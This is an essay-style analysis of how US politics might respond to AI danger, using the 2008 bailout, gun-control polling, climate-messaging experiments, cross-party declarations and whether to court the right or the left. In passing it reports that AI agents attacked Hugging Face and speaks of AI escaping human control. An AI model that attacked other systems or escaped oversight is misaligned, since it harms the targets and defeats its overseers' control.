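In the 2008 financial crisis, officials acted on expert advice that much of the public rejected. On 18 September, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke told congressional leaders that the financial system could collapse within days. They wanted up to $700 billion to buy bad assets from banks. In a Los Angeles Times/Bloomberg poll, 55% of Americans said the government should not use taxpayers' money to bail out private companies. A Pew poll that described the aim as keeping markets secure found 57% in favour, but calls to members of Congress were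 overwhelmingly hostile.

The House rejected the plan on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and share prices fell by about 7% that day. Four days later the House passed a revised version with the votes of 172 Democrats and 91 Republicans, and a Republican president signed it. It had taken leaders of both parties fifteen days to act on a shared judgment of the danger, five weeks before a presidential election. Their support for the plan later hurt some of them politically, including Senator Robert Bennett of Utah, who lost his party's nomination in 2010 partly because he had voted for it.

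Officials might act as quickly on AI as they did in the 2008 financial crisis, but they would have less authority and less visible evidence. Paulson and Bernanke led institutions with recognised authority over the problem, and doubters in Congress could see for themselves that share prices had fallen by 7% in a day. No official has comparable authority on whether an AI system is escaping control, and no public measure would show it as clearly.

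The opposite failure, in which voters agree but officials do nothing, happened in 2013. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Connecticut, more than 80% of Americans, including most Republicans, supported background checks for nearly all gun buyers. A bill to extend the checks won 54 votes in the Senate, six fewer than it needed. Opponents of gun control were a minority, but many of them cared enough to vote on that issue alone.

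AI seemed to be following a similar course in September 2026. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Trump was resisting a slowdown.

Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, argued that politicians of both parties were ignoring their voters because they feared the AI industry's campaign money. In a Politico survey that Wilkins cited, 62% of respondents (55% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats) said that if they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity, they would stop and hope that other laboratories did the same.

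The Politico survey gives a little evidence against premise 3, since majorities in both parties said they would stop their own project if they saw signs that it could destroy humanity. But respondents had to assume that the signs existed, and in a real crisis the parties might disagree about whether there were any. Stopping one's own project is also different from supporting a law that stops everyone's. Even after imagining the signs, 38% said they would carry on, and some of them may have reasoned, like a government in a stag hunt, that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

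Politicians did more after September than Wilkins expected, including Trump's voluntary agreement with the companies and the bills from senators of both parties. But Congress had passed no binding law on the danger by the election. Candidates who saw how poorly the industry's spending worked in November may be less afraid of it in 2028.

### Whether party conflict can help

Hans Noel told Axios in 2017 that new issues either become partisan or excite no one, which would rule out calm agreement. If Noel is right, keeping AI out of party politics could mean that politicians ignore it, and a fight between the parties might be better than that.

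Some polling supports this. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, so more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely gave politicians little reason to act. These voters may care more than the title implies. They may fear AI but worry more about next month's rent, or they may see no candidate who offers a solution.

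A party that campaigned on AI danger could change this. Its voters would hear about the issue constantly, journalists would cover the argument, and the other party would have to answer. After Republicans lost in November, Sean Spicer urged them to compete on AI safety, which he might not have done if Democrats had never made it an issue. But a campaign could also reduce agreement while drawing more attention to the issue, as happened with climate change.

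A party with enough power can also act without the other side's agreement, a possibility missing from premise 4. In 2010 Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act, a major expansion of health insurance, without a single Republican vote. Republicans promised for years to repeal it, but when they held the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2017, their last attempt failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51. By then millions of people had gained insurance they did not want to lose.

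Limits on AI would probably be easier to undo. Companies would know what a rule cost them, but people might never learn that it had saved them from a catastrophe. Rules that rest on a president's authority are even easier to undo. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to share the results of their safety tests with the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before most Americans could have noticed whether it was working.

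The risk grows with each election. Suppose every presidential election has a 40% chance of producing a president who would drop the limits. The limits would then have a 60% chance of surviving one election, but only a 22% chance of surviving three (0.6³). At those odds, limits that had to last twelve years would probably fail, even if the party that introduced them was sincere.

Other governments can make the same calculation. In the earlier example of two rival governments, slowing down made sense for each only if it was more than two thirds sure that the other would too. A promise with a 60% chance of surviving the next election would not meet that standard, so China might keep racing while the United States slowed down. A party acting alone has a much better chance with something it can finish quickly, such as shutting down a particular system and destroying every copy, provided that nobody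 has built another by the time the other party returns to power.

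## Ways of keeping AI danger out of party conflict

A law that only one party supports may not outlast that party's time in power, so many people who worry about AI want to keep it from becoming a partisan issue. Most of the evidence on how to do that comes from experiments on climate change and other older disputes, which are only a rough guide to AI.

### Messengers from both parties

Merkley and Stecula concluded that hearing Democrats warn about climate change made Republicans more sceptical, so hearing Republicans warn about it might do the opposite. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2019 in two competitive congressional districts, near St. Louis and Atlanta. The Journalist's Resource reports that they showed online videos about global warming for a month in randomly chosen zip codes. The speakers included a retired Air Force general, a former Republican congressman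 and an evangelical Christian academic. People in those zip codes saw about seven videos on average.

The researchers then surveyed 1,600 people, half of them from areas that had received the videos.

| Belief | Republicans without videos | Republicans with videos | Democrats without videos | Democrats with videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33% | 40% | 87% | 93% |
| Humans are causing it | 19% | 29% | 76% | 85% |
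| It will harm future generations | 25% | 41% | Not given | Not given |

Each group had only about 270 Republicans, so each difference between the groups has a margin of error of at least 7 or 8 points. The first difference could be due to chance, but the other two probably are not. It is less clear that the speakers caused the differences, because nobody saw the same videos with Democratic speakers. Democrats who saw the videos also gave more worried answers, by 6 to 9 points, though they had no special reason to trust a Republican congressman. The researchers did not measure how long the effects lasted.

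A much larger experiment found smaller effects. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and they worked about equally well on supporters of both parties. None persuaded people to give more money to environmental causes. The smaller experiment may have found larger effects because it used seven videos rather than one short message, but small studies also tend to exaggerate effects.

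Hearing from the other party's leaders can make party divisions worse. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. The researchers offered a random selection of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account shared 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the opposing side.

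The researchers measured opinions on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative, while Democrats did not change significantly. The estimated effect was 0.60 points for Republicans who answered every question about the posts correctly. That figure is probably too high, because it assigns the whole effect to 53 attentive people, although others must have read some of the posts. Bail and colleagues could not tell why Republicans became more conservative. The Republicans may have reacted against liberal views, or against politicians and other prominent people in general.

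These studies suggest that Republicans would be more receptive to warnings about AI danger from someone like Josh Hawley than from Barack Obama, though neither study tested that. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have also appealed jointly to both parties. Solender (2026) reported in September, in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, that they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. But Newt Gingrich later disowned the joint appeal on climate change that he made with Nancy Pelosi in 2008.

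Partisan messengers can also change how people understand the warning. For example, a general who calls AI a threat to national security may lead some listeners to conclude that the United States must build it before China does.

### Warning people before the dispute starts

Another approach is to warn people that someone will try to make the science look political. The political scientists Toby Bolsen and James Druckman tested such warnings, and corrections made afterwards, in nationally representative survey experiments. The 2,484 participants read about either fracking, which extracts oil and gas by forcing liquid into rock, or carbon nanotubes, tiny tubes with possible uses in energy production. Some read favourable scientific information. Others read a version that played up uncertainty to cast doubt on the science, either alone, after a warning about such tactics, or before a correction.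 *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen 2018) gives the average support for each technology on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What people read | Fracking | Carbon nanotubes |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Scientific information | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Politicized information | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Warning, then politicized information | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Politicized information, then correction | 3.7 | 4.0 |
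| The same correction, for people encouraged to be accurate | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The warning prevented about 80 to 90% of the damage, while the correction repaired less than half of it. The correction worked better on people the researchers had encouraged to be accurate.

According to Bolsen, neither warning people about politicizing claims nor correcting those claims worked when he and Druckman tried both on climate change in 2014, with 924 Democrats and Republicans. A statement of the scientific consensus made most groups more likely to believe that humans cause climate change, but not Republicans who knew a lot about politics and energy. Among less knowledgeable people in both parties, a politicizing claim removed nearly all of this effect, and neither method restored it. Only about 46 people in each of the four groups saw each message, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The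 2026 megastudy suggests that there is one, since its most successful messages, according to ScienceUpFirst, combined the scientific consensus with a warning about fake debates.

Warnings may therefore work best before people have taken sides, which would be a reason to use them on AI soon. But Bolsen and Druckman were defending conclusions that scientists largely agreed on, and AI researchers disagree about the chance of a catastrophe. An honest warning could protect narrower findings, such as the fact that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Campaigners who used a warning to dismiss all doubt about AI danger would be treating a real scientific disagreement as a political trick.

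### Bodies that both sides trust

A neutral body could give both parties the same facts. In Myrick's experiment on China, the nonpartisan experts' report brought the parties closer together, which gives this approach some support.

A body set up to be neutral can still lose one party's trust. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on science, under a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, they closed the office to save money, and some also thought it favoured Democrats.

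In November 2026, members of both parties formed a caucus on AI safety (Wheatley 2026: *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). A caucus is an informal group that cannot pass laws or demand documents, but it can help members find bills they all support. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, who saw support in both parties for safety requirements, possibly including independent testing and incident reports.

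The main drawback of a balanced body is that it can be slow. If it can issue a warning only when its Democratic and Republican members agree, a few doubters can delay the warning until the danger is obvious to everyone, which may be too late.

### Keeping AI apart from other causes

Campaigners can also avoid linking AI danger to issues that already divide the parties. The best evidence for this is the Zika experiment, in which linking the virus to global warming reduced concern in one group without raising it in the other.

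Supporters of this approach want people known for warning about AI to stay quiet about unrelated subjects, such as housing or the Middle East, because each opinion on these gives some listeners a reason to distrust what they say about AI. They do not want to avoid politics altogether, since limits on AI require laws and probably treaties.

Campaigners who stay out of the fight over data centers lose potential allies in a movement that won nearly all its local votes in November. They also cannot stop opponents from linking AI danger to other political causes, as Marc Andreessen did by listing existential risk beside sustainability. And some people think the subjects really are connected. Someone who expects a small group to seize power with AI, and then lose control of the AI, cannot warn about the danger without talking about who owns the companies.

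### Stressing harms closer to home

Some campaigners would rather talk about jobs and children than about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking for the most and least compelling of four messages.

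Messages about jobs scored highest on average, messages about children came second, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last of the six themes in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did well mainly with Trump voters and the oldest people.

The scores show only which messages people preferred over others, so extinction could still have come last even if everyone in the survey had been willing to sign a petition about it. Nobody had to sign anything, and people in separate focus groups cared about jobs but rarely connected their own jobs to political action. The survey also took place before the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings of September 2026, so messages about extinction might do better now.

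Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to start with familiar harms and use the resulting pressure to win broader rules, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability. Those rules could also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. But this advice goes well beyond the survey results, because the survey did not test whether people who become worried about chatbots later support limits on more dangerous systems. They acknowledge that such campaigns could stop at shallow measures such as age limits, or provoke the industry into dismissing AI risk as a moral panic.

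Children are probably a better subject than jobs for reaching both parties. In the Annenberg survey, employed Democrats were much more likely than employed Republicans to worry about losing work to AI, so a campaign about jobs could widen the partisan gap. Protecting children has already won support from a prominent Republican, Governor Ron DeSantis. In March 2026 he told Florida's agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. They planned training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

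A parent who fills in that form may never have thought about humans losing control of AI. If Congress then passed a law that made chatbots safe for children, many parents might reasonably feel the problem was solved.

### Statements signed by left and right

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, lists computer scientists, economists, evangelical leaders and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck among the supporters. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* adds Susan Rice, a national security adviser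 to Obama, and Mike Mullen, once the highest-ranking American military officer.

The signers supported the same remedy but could have different reasons for doing so. Gizmodo quotes the statement's list of concerns, which ranged from "human economic obsolescence" and lost freedoms to extinction. Someone could sign because they expected superintelligence to take people's jobs, even if they thought humans were very unlikely to lose control of it.

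Supporters drafted a second, broader statement in New Orleans in January 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), and published it in March. The version at humanstatement.org, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), contains 33 principles on human control, monopolies, family life, liberty and corporate responsibility. Bannon, Beck and Rice signed again, along with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed.

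Some of the principles are demanding, including a ban on superintelligence similar to the earlier one. But a signature on such a long list does not show which principles mattered to the signer. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the declaration but said that some of its provisions on liability and competition needed more work.

*AI Principles* (2026) reports a February poll of 1,004 likely voters, conducted for the declaration. Respondents were less enthusiastic about banning superintelligence than about keeping AI under human control.

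| Principle | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Not sure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators must be able to shut down powerful AI promptly | 69% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| Humanity must remain in control of AI | 67% | 16% | 14% | 4% |
| No superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support | 45% | 24% | 24% | 9% |

Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) emphasises that 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters preferred its general approach over fast, lightly regulated development. But the poll question combined human control with protecting children, safeguarding privacy and holding companies responsible, so a voter who cared only about protecting children had good reason to choose the same answer.

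Groups on the left and right have sometimes described the danger more directly. On 16 September 2026, the progressive consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies were among the signers of a letter to Senate leaders that called the risks of advanced AI "catastrophic and plausibly existential". The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)), asked for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. It also asked Congress to let states keep stricter laws, which could lose it support from Republicans who want a single national rule.

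No published study appears to have measured whether these statements changed anyone's mind. They have shown politicians in each party that some of their own side want a ban, which could make it easier to support one. But when Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a ban in September 2026, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026) both attributed it to leading progressives. Many voters heard about it as a proposal from the left, even though Bannon had supported the idea for almost a year.

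### Whether to court the right, build on the left or avoid both

People who worry about AI disagree about which party to approach. The best argument for courting the right is that a strict law is unlikely to pass without Republican votes before January 2029, when Trump leaves office. Liberals are also more worried already, so another speech to them may achieve less than one to conservatives. Critics answer that the Republicans most worried about AI have little influence over Trump's policy. They also fear that campaigners will promise to beat China to please the right, which could speed up development.

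Some people would rather build a movement on the left because, they say, it already has worried voters, unions and experience of fighting large companies. Some of them argue that people concerned about AI came to trust business too much because they kept away from the left. In their view, many joined AI companies to make the technology safer and ended up helping those companies race. But many people on the left think AI is an overhyped product that does not work, and so have little reason to fear losing control of it. A movement based mainly on the left would also make it easier for Republicans to dismiss the danger as a Democratic cause.

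Avoiding both parties leaves each free to change its mind without appearing to surrender. It might also keep technical questions with experts for longer. But it may leave the issue of AI danger without a powerful champion. Few voters rank AI among their most important issues, so politicians who hear only from neutral experts can easily put off a decision.

Whether to focus on winning Republican support or enlarging a movement on the left depends partly on how soon a dangerous AI system might appear. If one could appear before 2029, persuading a few more Republican senators would probably help more. With more time, a large movement could help elect a president who shares its view, but the next president might undo the resulting rules.

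Campaigners can approach both parties, as the AI super PACs did, but telling conservatives that AI threatens religion and liberals that it threatens wages will not lead them to a shared judgment. Each audience would worry about something different, and neither would know whether the other feared losing control of AI. Agreement would be more likely if a conservative and a liberal each gave their own audience the same account of that danger.
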